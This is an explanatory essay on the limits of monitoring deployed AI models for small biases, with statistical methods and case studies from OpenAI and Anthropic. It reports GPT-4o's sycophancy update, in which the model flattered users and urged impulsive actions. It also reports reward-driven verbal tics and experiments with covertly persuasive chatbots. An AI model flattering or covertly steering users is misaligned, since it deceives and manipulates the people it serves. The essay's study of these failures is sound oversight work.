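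The figure also combines bias in all directions. A model that favored each side equally often and one that always favored the same side could have the same rate of bias, but only the second would have a systematic bias. To measure the systematic bias, OpenAI would have to report the two directions separately, as Eloundou and colleagues did when they subtracted reverse stereotypes from stereotypes.

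#### Conversations that could undermine a user's judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with the model's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

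Anthropic estimates that about one in 1,300 conversations has severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, compared with one in 2,100 for moral judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. At 100 million chatbot conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%).

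That interval is narrow because the sample was large, but it doesn't account for the grader's errors. In validation, more than 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of a person's rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe would still meet it. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs occurred in about one in 245 conversations, roughly five times as often as severe potential. If the grader rated one in 20 moderate cases as severe, about a quarter of the reported severe cases would be wrong. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

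### Separating a change in the model from a change in its use

A reported rate can change because the developer measures it differently. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI estimated that 56 in 100,000 of the model's responses would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an apparent fall of 85%. But when OpenAI ran both models through the same updated simulation, it found no significant difference in harassment. Almost all of the fall must have come from the new measuring method.

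Users change even when the monitoring method stays the same. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in disempowerment potential using more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

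High-risk topics such as relationships had become more common, which explains part of the rise, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have made fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people rated conversations about those mistakes and personal conversations became a larger share of the sample. The rise continued over several months instead of happening all at once on release. Sharma and colleagues could not attribute it to any single cause from these data.

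#### Adjusting for a changing mix

Suppose the screening model passes 60% of the second group's applications for warehouse jobs and 40% of those for office jobs. If these applicants apply equally for both, the overall pass rate is 50.0%. If the share applying for office jobs then rises to 52.5%, the pass rate becomes:

0.475 × 60% + 0.525 × 40% = 49.5%

The rate has fallen by half a percentage point although the model has not changed. To remove this effect, the company can standardize the rate, which means weighting the current pass rate in each category by a fixed share:

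standardized rate = sum of (fixed share × current pass rate)

With the original shares, this gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50.0%, so the apparent fall disappears. Standardizing corrects only for categories the company records. If the office jobs also became more senior, their pass rate might fall for reasons unrelated to the model.

The company can apply a stricter test by running the same set of old applications through the live system every week. Any systematic change in the results must then come from the model or its system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives it. The company can tell these apart by running the old model with the new instructions and comparing the results. The fixed set must be large enough to reveal a small change, and it becomes less representative as incoming applications change.

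#### Keeping a small group on the old model

A holdout, in which some applications still go to the old model, lets the company compare both models on new applications from the same period. But a small holdout may not be sensitive enough. If 1% of the second group's 5 million applications went to the old model over a year, the smallest detectable change in that group's pass rate would be 0.63 percentage points. Detecting a change of half a percentage point would require sending about 1.6% of the group's applications to the old model.

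The company would need about 3% of all applications to find out whether the gap between the groups had widened by half a point. It would also have to keep paying to run the old model. Both models would need the same system prompt, because otherwise the comparison would measure the combined effect of changing the model and the prompt.

#### Control charts

A company also needs a rule for deciding when a change is large enough to investigate. Factories have long used control charts, which plot a measurement over time between limits that chance alone rarely crosses. The screening service receives about 13,700 applications a day from the second group. If the group's true pass rate is 50%, the daily rate has a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. Limits three standard deviations from the average would be 48.7% and 51.3%, and chance would cause a false alarm about once in 370 days.

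If the pass rate fell to 49.5%, the daily figure would cross the lower limit on only about 3% of days. The company would wait about 30 days on average for an alarm. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small shortfalls:

new total = larger of 0 and (old total + 49.75% − today's pass rate)

The 49.75% is halfway between the normal rate and the rate the company wants to detect. Under normal conditions, the total keeps returning to zero, but after the fall it grows by about a quarter of a point a day on average. With an alarm at 1.8 points and a similar total for detecting increases, this chart has about the same false alarm rate. It would detect the fall in about eight days, after roughly 550 extra rejections instead of 2,000.

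These calculations hold only if the daily rate varies by chance alone. Real traffic also changes with the season and the jobs on offer, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found considerable variation even within one model's deployment. Wider limits would prevent false alarms but delay detection, so charting a standardized rate is better. Like other comparisons with an earlier version, a control chart misses a bias that was there from the first day.

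### The smallest gap that complete monitoring can detect

Even a company that analyzes every decision cannot detect an arbitrarily small bias, because chance still affects the results. Suppose the model makes *N* decisions, half for each group, with a pass rate near 50%. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.25 / (*N*/2) + 0.25 / (*N*/2)) = 1/√*N*

For 80% power, the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors, so the minimum detectable effect is:

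2.8/√*N*

With a billion decisions, the smallest difference in rejection rates that the company could reliably detect is 0.00885 percentage points. Across the second group's 500 million decisions, that would mean about 44,000 extra rejections. The company would have only a 29% chance of detecting a bias half that size, which would cause about 22,000.

| Decisions analyzed | Smallest detectable gap (points) | Decisions shifted by that gap |
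|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.089 | 4,400 |
| 1 billion | 0.0089 | 44,000 |
| 100 billion | 0.00089 | 443,000 |

With a hundred times as many decisions, monitoring can detect a gap one-tenth the size, but a gap just too small to detect can affect ten times as many people. The screening model's bias is well above the smallest gap detectable in a year's 10 million decisions, provided the groups are equally qualified.

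The floor is lower when the decision is less common. For a base rate *p*, the number of shifted decisions at the limit is:

2.8 × √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

At a base rate of 1%, a billion decisions would be enough to detect a shift of about 8,800 decisions. At a base rate of one in 100,000, they would be enough to detect a shift of about 280, although that would be a relative change of almost 6%.

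Matched replays also let the company detect smaller gaps. If it replayed all 500 million of the second group's applications with only the name changed, and 5% of the pairs got different decisions, it could detect a gap that shifted a net 14,000 decisions.

The replay would also avoid a more serious problem with live data. At this scale, a real difference of 0.01 percentage points between groups in the share of qualified applicants would look like a bias. No company knows its applicants' qualifications that precisely, and more data would not remove the uncertainty. For an ordinary comparison of live results, 44,000 is therefore a best case.

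### What outsiders can measure

People without access to a company's traffic can sometimes see a model's influence in published writing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, studied more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They projected each word's 2024 frequency from earlier trends, then looked for words that appeared far more often than projected. "Delves" was one of the clearest examples.

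The method gives a minimum for how many abstracts language models helped to write. Suppose 20% of abstracts would normally contain at least one word from a chosen list, but 33% do. The method then estimates that models helped to write at least 13% of the abstracts. The true share could be much higher, because a model can edit an abstract without using any of the listed words. Kobak and colleagues estimated that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

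Nobody could reliably identify these abstracts one at a time, but the shift is clear across millions of them. The cause of a later change in the count is harder to determine. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve" became less common after people began pointing it out as a sign of AI writing. Some authors may now remove such words, while others may pick them up from reading AI-written text. A falling count therefore doesn't show that people are using models less.

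Outsiders can also test a model through its API, the connection other software uses to send it requests. They send the same short prompts at regular intervals and record the probabilities of the possible next tokens. A tester would need only enough runs to detect a fall in the probability of "pass" from 52.0% to 51.5% and rule out small numerical differences between the provider's computers as the cause.

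Such a test can reveal an unannounced change, but the tester needs matched pairs to show whether the change introduced a bias. Some providers do not reveal token probabilities. A consumer app may also use a different system prompt from the API, so its users could see a change that the test would miss.

### Reports and planned studies in drug safety

Drug regulators also have to find rare harms after release, and they use reports to decide what to study. In trials of RotaShield, a vaccine against a common stomach infection in infants, a dangerous bowel obstruction called intussusception occurred in five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 others. The difference was not statistically significant, and US regulators licensed the vaccine in August 1998. By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition, and health officials recommended suspending its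 use. Planned studies then confirmed the link. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

The reports alone could not establish that rate. Many cases go unreported, publicity leads to more reports, and some infants would have developed the condition anyway. Analysts therefore often compare proportions. If 4% of complaints about a new AI model concerned flattery, compared with 1% for other models, the proportional reporting ratio would be 4. That would be a reason to investigate, but not an estimate of how often the model flatters people. A matched replay or a randomized experiment could confirm whether it flatters people more than other models do.

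This approach depends on someone noticing the harm. Doctors can recognize a bowel obstruction, but a job applicant can't tell that a half-point bias caused a rejection. For the screening model, the company would have to schedule comparisons between the groups instead of waiting for complaints.

### What EU law requires after release

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that screen job applications as high-risk. Providers of these systems must have a plan for monitoring them after release, and must systematically collect and analyze data on their performance throughout their lifetime. Providers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias if this is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards.

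The Act originally scheduled these duties to begin for hiring systems on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as December 2, 2027, and replacing a compulsory template for the monitoring plan with guidance. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay.

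Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring could qualify. But a provider can report only what it has discovered, and the Act does not say how small a bias the monitoring must detect. A company could check 1,000 applications from each group every month, find no statistically significant difference, and never learn of a half-percentage-point gap.

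## Incidents in which small biases passed testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of four problems from 2025 and 2026 that passed their tests and reached users. The problems differ widely in size, and none closely matches the screening model's half-point bias. An update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users so openly that they complained immediately. OpenAI's "goblin" habit was harmless. Anthropic's serving faults were software errors that at first affected under 1% of requests to one model. An instruction in Anthropic's coding agent lowered one test result by 3%.

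### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, with the model flattering users, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Neither account quantifies the increase in flattery.

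The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal, a score that training uses to make some answers more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably amplified the shift toward flattery.

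Before release, the model did well on tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

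OpenAI says some of the experts who try each model by hand felt that the new version's behavior was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning but gave more weight to the A/B results.

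Users began complaining right away. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said behavior problems could block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an early trial stage for volunteers.

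The restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback reversed the increase in flattery that users had objected to, but left the flattery already present in the March version. The next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, but it did not arrive until August.

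### How a reward for goblins spread through training

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that users had complained of an overfamiliar tone, so the company looked for verbal tics. It counted these two words only because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses and asked for the check, and the result did not seem alarming.

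A 175% rise can still be tiny in absolute terms. If "goblin" had appeared in 1 of every 10,000 responses (an invented base rate), it would now appear in 2.75 of every 10,000. A tester would need about 96,000 responses from each model to detect that change with 80% power. ChatGPT produced that many about every three seconds in mid-2025, and software can count a word without a grader's errors, so the hard part was thinking to check for that word.

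Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personality settings. One of them, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore far more common under Nerdy than elsewhere, by a factor of:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The Nerdy setting's instructions asked for playful language, which partly explains the creature words, but training explains more. OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style, and its researchers compared the scores of answers to the same task with and without creature words. The answers with creature words tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets, compared with about half expected if creature words had no effect on the reward.

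OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, and some of those answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. A model trained on these examples then used the words more readily, with or without the Nerdy instructions. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics too.

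This account is plausible, but anything else that encouraged creature words in all conditions would also have caused a parallel rise. Retraining a model without the Nerdy reward would be a more direct test. GPT-5.5 is some evidence for the account, because it never had the Nerdy setting and still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the setting where it began. A political slant could spread in the same way and would be harder to notice, because it need not involve unusual words.

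OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March, about four months after the first count. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quoted the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

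### Faults in the systems that run Claude

A model's behavior can also change while the model stays the same. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults in the systems Anthropic uses to run Claude. The first began on August 5, 2025, and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic divided work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31.

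Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so the fault affected some people repeatedly. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

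The 0.8% is the share of requests exposed to the fault. The average loss of quality must have been smaller. Suppose a wrong server lowered the chance of completing a task from 50% to 40% (invented figures):

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after August 5 | 0.08 | 6.1 million |
| All traffic before August 5 and in the worst hour | 1.6 | 15,300 |
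| Right servers and wrong servers | 10 | 385 |

An engineer who suspected the servers could have confirmed the fault with a few hundred requests of each kind, instead of the millions needed to confirm it from the average alone.

Anthropic relied on standard benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by staff and initial releases to small groups. These checks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change.

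Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, thirty days after the fault began, but the fix did not reach every platform until September 18. In *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, the company thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the faults. It developed more sensitive tests, said it would run them continuously on the live service, and added a check for unexpected characters.

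InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected that Anthropic was relying on more model evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests, which check single pieces of code. His criticism is fair for the word-selection fault, because code that ranks probabilities has a definite right answer. But the fault occurred only in certain configurations and could change when engineers turned on debugging tools, so a simple unit test might have missed it too.

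### A brevity instruction in Claude Code

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

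Anthropic does not give the number of tasks in that evaluation, or say whether 3% means percentage points or a relative fall. The number of tasks matters because a small test can show a 3-point difference by chance. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran one model ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems without changing anything. Scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by at least 3 points. A paired test on the individual problems correctly detected no change.

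If adding the line changed the outcome on 10% of tasks, a test would need about 870 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in two models, but somewhat more likely because the drop was noticed among a larger set of results. Withdrawing one line had little downside for Anthropic, so it did not need stronger evidence to act.

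Users had been complaining since early March, so the brevity line cannot have caused the first complaints. On March 4, Anthropic had reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, which it considered a reasonable tradeoff for the speed. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

A separate fault, introduced on March 26, affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when the user returned, but it kept clearing it on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10. Because three changes reached different users on different dates,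 the complaints looked like a general decline.

Some users provided evidence as well as impressions. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, describes an analysis in which Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, argued that Claude no longer took a "research-first" approach to its work. Anthropic said that people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible. It now plans to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, and gradually release any change that might lower quality.

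### What exposed the problems

| Problem | Time in use before a fix | What led the developer to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 3 days | Users' complaints, after doubts among expert testers |
| Goblins | About 4 months | Complaints about tone, one researcher's request, then counts in live traffic |
| Misrouted Claude requests | 30 days | Users' reports |
| Brevity instruction | 4 days | A broader evaluation, during an investigation that earlier complaints had prompted |

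Complaints played some part in each of these cases, but they pointed directly to the problem only in the GPT-4o case. They work best when a single answer looks wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team assigned engineers full-time to investigate reports that the agent had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown an immediate problem. The engineers found several small problems, including a fault that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but a user who sees Korean in the middle of an English answer will remember it. A fault that made answers slightly less accurate in the same share of sessions would probably have gone unreported.

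Complaints also rise when developers can find nothing wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes earlier waves of complaints about GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude in August 2024. Many people attributed these to habituation, in which users stop being impressed and start noticing flaws. In a 2024 statement quoted by Willison (2024), Anthropic said that its initial investigation showed no widespread issues and that it had not changed the model. The lack of changes is better evidence that the model had not declined than the investigation is, because Anthropic's evaluations missed a real decline a year later.

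Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) again raised habituation as a possible explanation for users' complaints. It was published on April 16, a week before Anthropic reported three actual causes. Like reports of drug side effects, a wave of complaints is a reason to investigate but doesn't measure the problem.

It is less clear how far developers should trust expert testers' impressions. The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update were right, and OpenAI now gives such judgments more weight. But nobody has published how often testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. If that happens with most releases, their warning about GPT-4o was less informative than it looks in hindsight.

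### Biases that leave no report

A problem becomes a published incident only if someone notices it and the developer finds the cause and decides to write about it. Large, sudden and strange changes are the most likely to be published. Suppose models in use had 10 large biases, each with an 80% chance of being reported, and 90 small ones, each with a 2% chance. Developers would report about eight large biases and two small ones, even though small biases were nine times as common.

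Estimating the number of small biases from the number of reports requires knowing how likely each bias is to be found and reported. Two reports could come from 20 biases that each had a 10% chance of being reported, or from 2,000 that each had a 0.1% chance. The four incidents show that unwanted changes can pass several kinds of test, but not how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common. They also can't be used to rank developers, because a company that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings will appear to have more problems than one that does neither.

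OpenAI's engineers published the findings of a determined search for faults in Codex on October 31, 2025, but they had missed another one. Fitch, an outside developer, traces it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a version released on October 1. The fault remained until Fitch reported its cause on January 8, 2026.

A developer could estimate what its checks miss by planting known biases in test versions of a model and counting how many the checks find. Arcuschin and colleagues planted strong biases, but a fair trial would have to include some as small as half a percentage point.

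## How much a small bias changes what people think and decide

A slanted answer does no harm until someone reads it, and usually not until it changes what that person believes or does. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate receiving a persuasive message from accepting it. Adding the number of users and the chance that a changed belief leads to action gives a rough total:

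decisions changed = users × share who receive the slant × share who accept it × share who act on it

Suppose 100 million people use a model that describes a tax proposal too favorably. If 20% of them ask about the proposal, 1% of those change their minds, and 5% of those vote differently as a result, the slant changes 10,000 votes. If only 1% ask about it, the slant changes 500. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a low rate at any one step reduces the total.

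The effect of a small bias on political views may be limited mainly by how few people discuss politics with AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in the journal Science, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (under 1%) were willing to talk politics with an AI. However, people who decline a political conversation may still ask a chatbot how a new tax would affect them.

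The link from belief to action is also often weak, and advice can change what people do without first changing what they believe. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI assistant about inflation and their finances. The assistant generally recommended spending less. The conversation hardly changed people's understanding of economics or their uncertainty, but it did change how their expectations affected their spending. An opinion survey could miss a bias that works this way.

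### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the effect of a slanted chatbot in everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

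Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The sample size gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. With three equal groups of about 1,053 people, the standard error of the difference between two groups could be as large as 2.2 points, which would make the 95% confidence interval −3.3 to +5.3 points. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions might narrow that interval by about 40%. The experiment therefore rules out a covert effect close to 21 points, but it probably cannot distinguish a 1-point effect from no effect or a 3-point one. Without such an adjustment, reliably detecting a 1-point shift could take about 39,000 people per group.

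Velez and colleagues find the result reassuring. They argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. Those experiments do show large effects. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes one of them, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covered nearly 20,000 conversations. AI moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, and also got people to give more real money to charity. But Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside studies. That is a good argument against large effects, but a weaker one against a shift of 1 point over several months, which would be hard to separate from ordinary changes in public opinion.

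*Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, a study of stereotypes in language, argues that even a small systematic bias can matter when models spread it through billions of interactions a day. If a bias affected one percent of 100 million users, it would affect a million people.

That multiplication can mislead because the experimental chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. In an evenly divided population, it would move equal numbers in each direction and leave the overall balance unchanged. A model that always favored the same side could win over only the 50 million people on the other side, so a 1-point effect would mean 500,000 converts. This is more than the 340,000 votes that researchers attributed to Facebook's 2010 voting message. But the uncertainty grows too. The unadjusted interval would run from 1.6 million people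 moving the wrong way to 2.6 million converts, so the experiment leaves open whether the total effect is large.

### Slanted help with writing

People may be easier to influence when a model helps them write. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Some of them had an AI assistant that offered slanted suggestions for completing their sentences. In a survey afterwards, the attitudes of people in this group had moved in the direction of the slant, even if they had not accepted the suggested text. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

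Biased suggestions from an AI assistant shifted people's attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, and warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. One explanation is that people come to believe what they have written themselves. The researchers deliberately set the assistant to take sides and measured attitudes right after the task, so the result does not show whether a slight bias would change opinions or whether the change lasts.

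Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, tested whether a model's gender bias carries over into what students write. Each of 123 undergraduates wrote a career plan for an invented graduate. The graduate's biography was the same for every student, except that the name and pronouns were either male or female. Some students worked alone, some with a neutral model and some with a model instructed to suggest stereotyped careers. A classifier counted the sentences that described the graduate as independent or ambitious. The gap below is the share of such sentences in plans for men minus the share in plans for women.

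| Help with writing | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Essays suggesting a stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 1.3 to 22.7 | 45% |
| Neutral model | 3.2 | −5.4 to 12.2 | 39% |
| Biased model | 24.2 | 15.0 to 33.0 | 71% |

None of the 42 students who used the biased model reported noticing anything unusual. When the models wrote essays by themselves, the gap was 34.3 points for the biased one and 1.9 for the neutral one. About two-thirds of the difference between the models therefore reached the students' essays:

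(24.2 − 3.2) / (34.3 − 1.9) = 0.65

The comparison with students who worked alone is less certain. Hossain and colleagues report that the biased model produced a significantly larger gap than no AI. The difference is 12.5 points, but the published group sizes and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about −2 to +27. The evidence for more stereotyped job suggestions is stronger (p = 0.024).

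If two-thirds of a much smaller bias also carried over, a half-point bias in the model would shift the essays by about a third of a point. The study did not test this, and students might ignore faint suggestions more often than strong ones, or notice them less.

### Model errors and human forecasts

People's mistakes may stop canceling out when many of them consult models that make similar mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models from different companies 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the design-effect formula, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would.

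Spiro then looked for signs that such errors had reached people by comparing the crowd's forecasts before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open at the time. The crowd had moved toward the models' answers, but it had also moved toward the correct answers, as people do when they learn more. After allowing for that, the crowd moved an estimated 0.23 points toward the models' answers for every 10 points of disagreement with them (95% interval −0.27 to +0.73).

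This null result is weak evidence against an influence. The study had only 23% power to detect an influence of the size it measured, and its minimum detectable effect was 0.63 points per 10. Its standard error implies that detecting the measured effect with 80% power would take about 1,300 questions, though Spiro suggests about 500 would be enough. The forecasters were also unusually skilled and far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers. Finally, the comparison used later models, not the version of ChatGPT available that winter.

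### Three ways harm can grow with exposure

All these experiments measured effects at one level of exposure. Predicting the total for a widely used model also requires knowing what happens when each person sees more slanted answers. Suppose 10 such answers change the minds of 0.1% of readers. After *x* answers, the share might be:

- proportional: 0.0001 × *x*
- leveling off: 0.002 × *x* / (*x* + 10)
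- accelerating: 0.00001 × *x*²

For 100 million readers, the same slant then gives very different totals:

| Slanted answers per person | Proportional | Leveling off | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 133,000 | 400,000 |
| 100 | 1 million | 182,000 | 10 million |
| An average of 20, with a fifth of people seeing 100 and the rest none | 200,000 | 36,000 | 2 million |

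These curves would be indistinguishable in an experiment with 10 answers per person, but at 100 answers they differ by a factor of 55. The last row shows that average exposure is enough to predict total harm only if harm is proportional to exposure. If harm accelerates with exposure, a few heavy users may account for most of it.

For persuasion, the eight-week experiment is evidence against rapid acceleration over that period, but it can't show which of the other two curves is correct. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to several levels of exposure and follow them for longer.

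Acceleration would be more likely if people absorbed a model's bias and passed it on. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased system kept making the same errors when they worked without it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judging whether groups of faces looked more happy or sad became more biased after seeing a biased AI's answers. These experiments show that people can pick up a bias from an AI, but not that the bias keeps growing.

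Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, model how a bias could spread through a social network. They first asked nine models to draft or improve posts on contested subjects while keeping the writer's meaning. The edits still tended to shift posts in one direction, for example in favor of gun control. In the mathematical model, opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and each person repeatedly averages an original opinion with other people's AI-edited posts:

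new opinion = *λ* × original opinion + (1 − *λ*) × average edited opinion of others

Here *λ* is the person's stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, which pulls it toward the AI's own neutral point, *ν*. Suppose everyone starts at 0.50, *ν* is 0.60, *m* is 0.95 and *λ* is 0.2. The AI shifts each post by 0.005, or half a point on a 100-point scale. The average opinion moves by 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004 in the first round, and each later round adds 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 times as much as the one before:

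final shift = 0.004 / (1 − 0.76) = 0.017

The network more than triples the half-point slant, but the growth slows from the start and then stops because people in this model never entirely give up their original opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran their simulations on real social networks but did not observe real opinions changing this way.

### Persuasion and automated decisions

People can better resist a chatbot's persuasion when they know about its bias or purpose. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Warning them beforehand that it was biased against their party reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%), and those given the strongest warning argued back more. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing people a chatbot's persuasive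 purpose and exact instructions made it less persuasive on all 60 political issues tested, while a simple label had little effect. Developers cannot give such warnings if they do not know about their model's bias.

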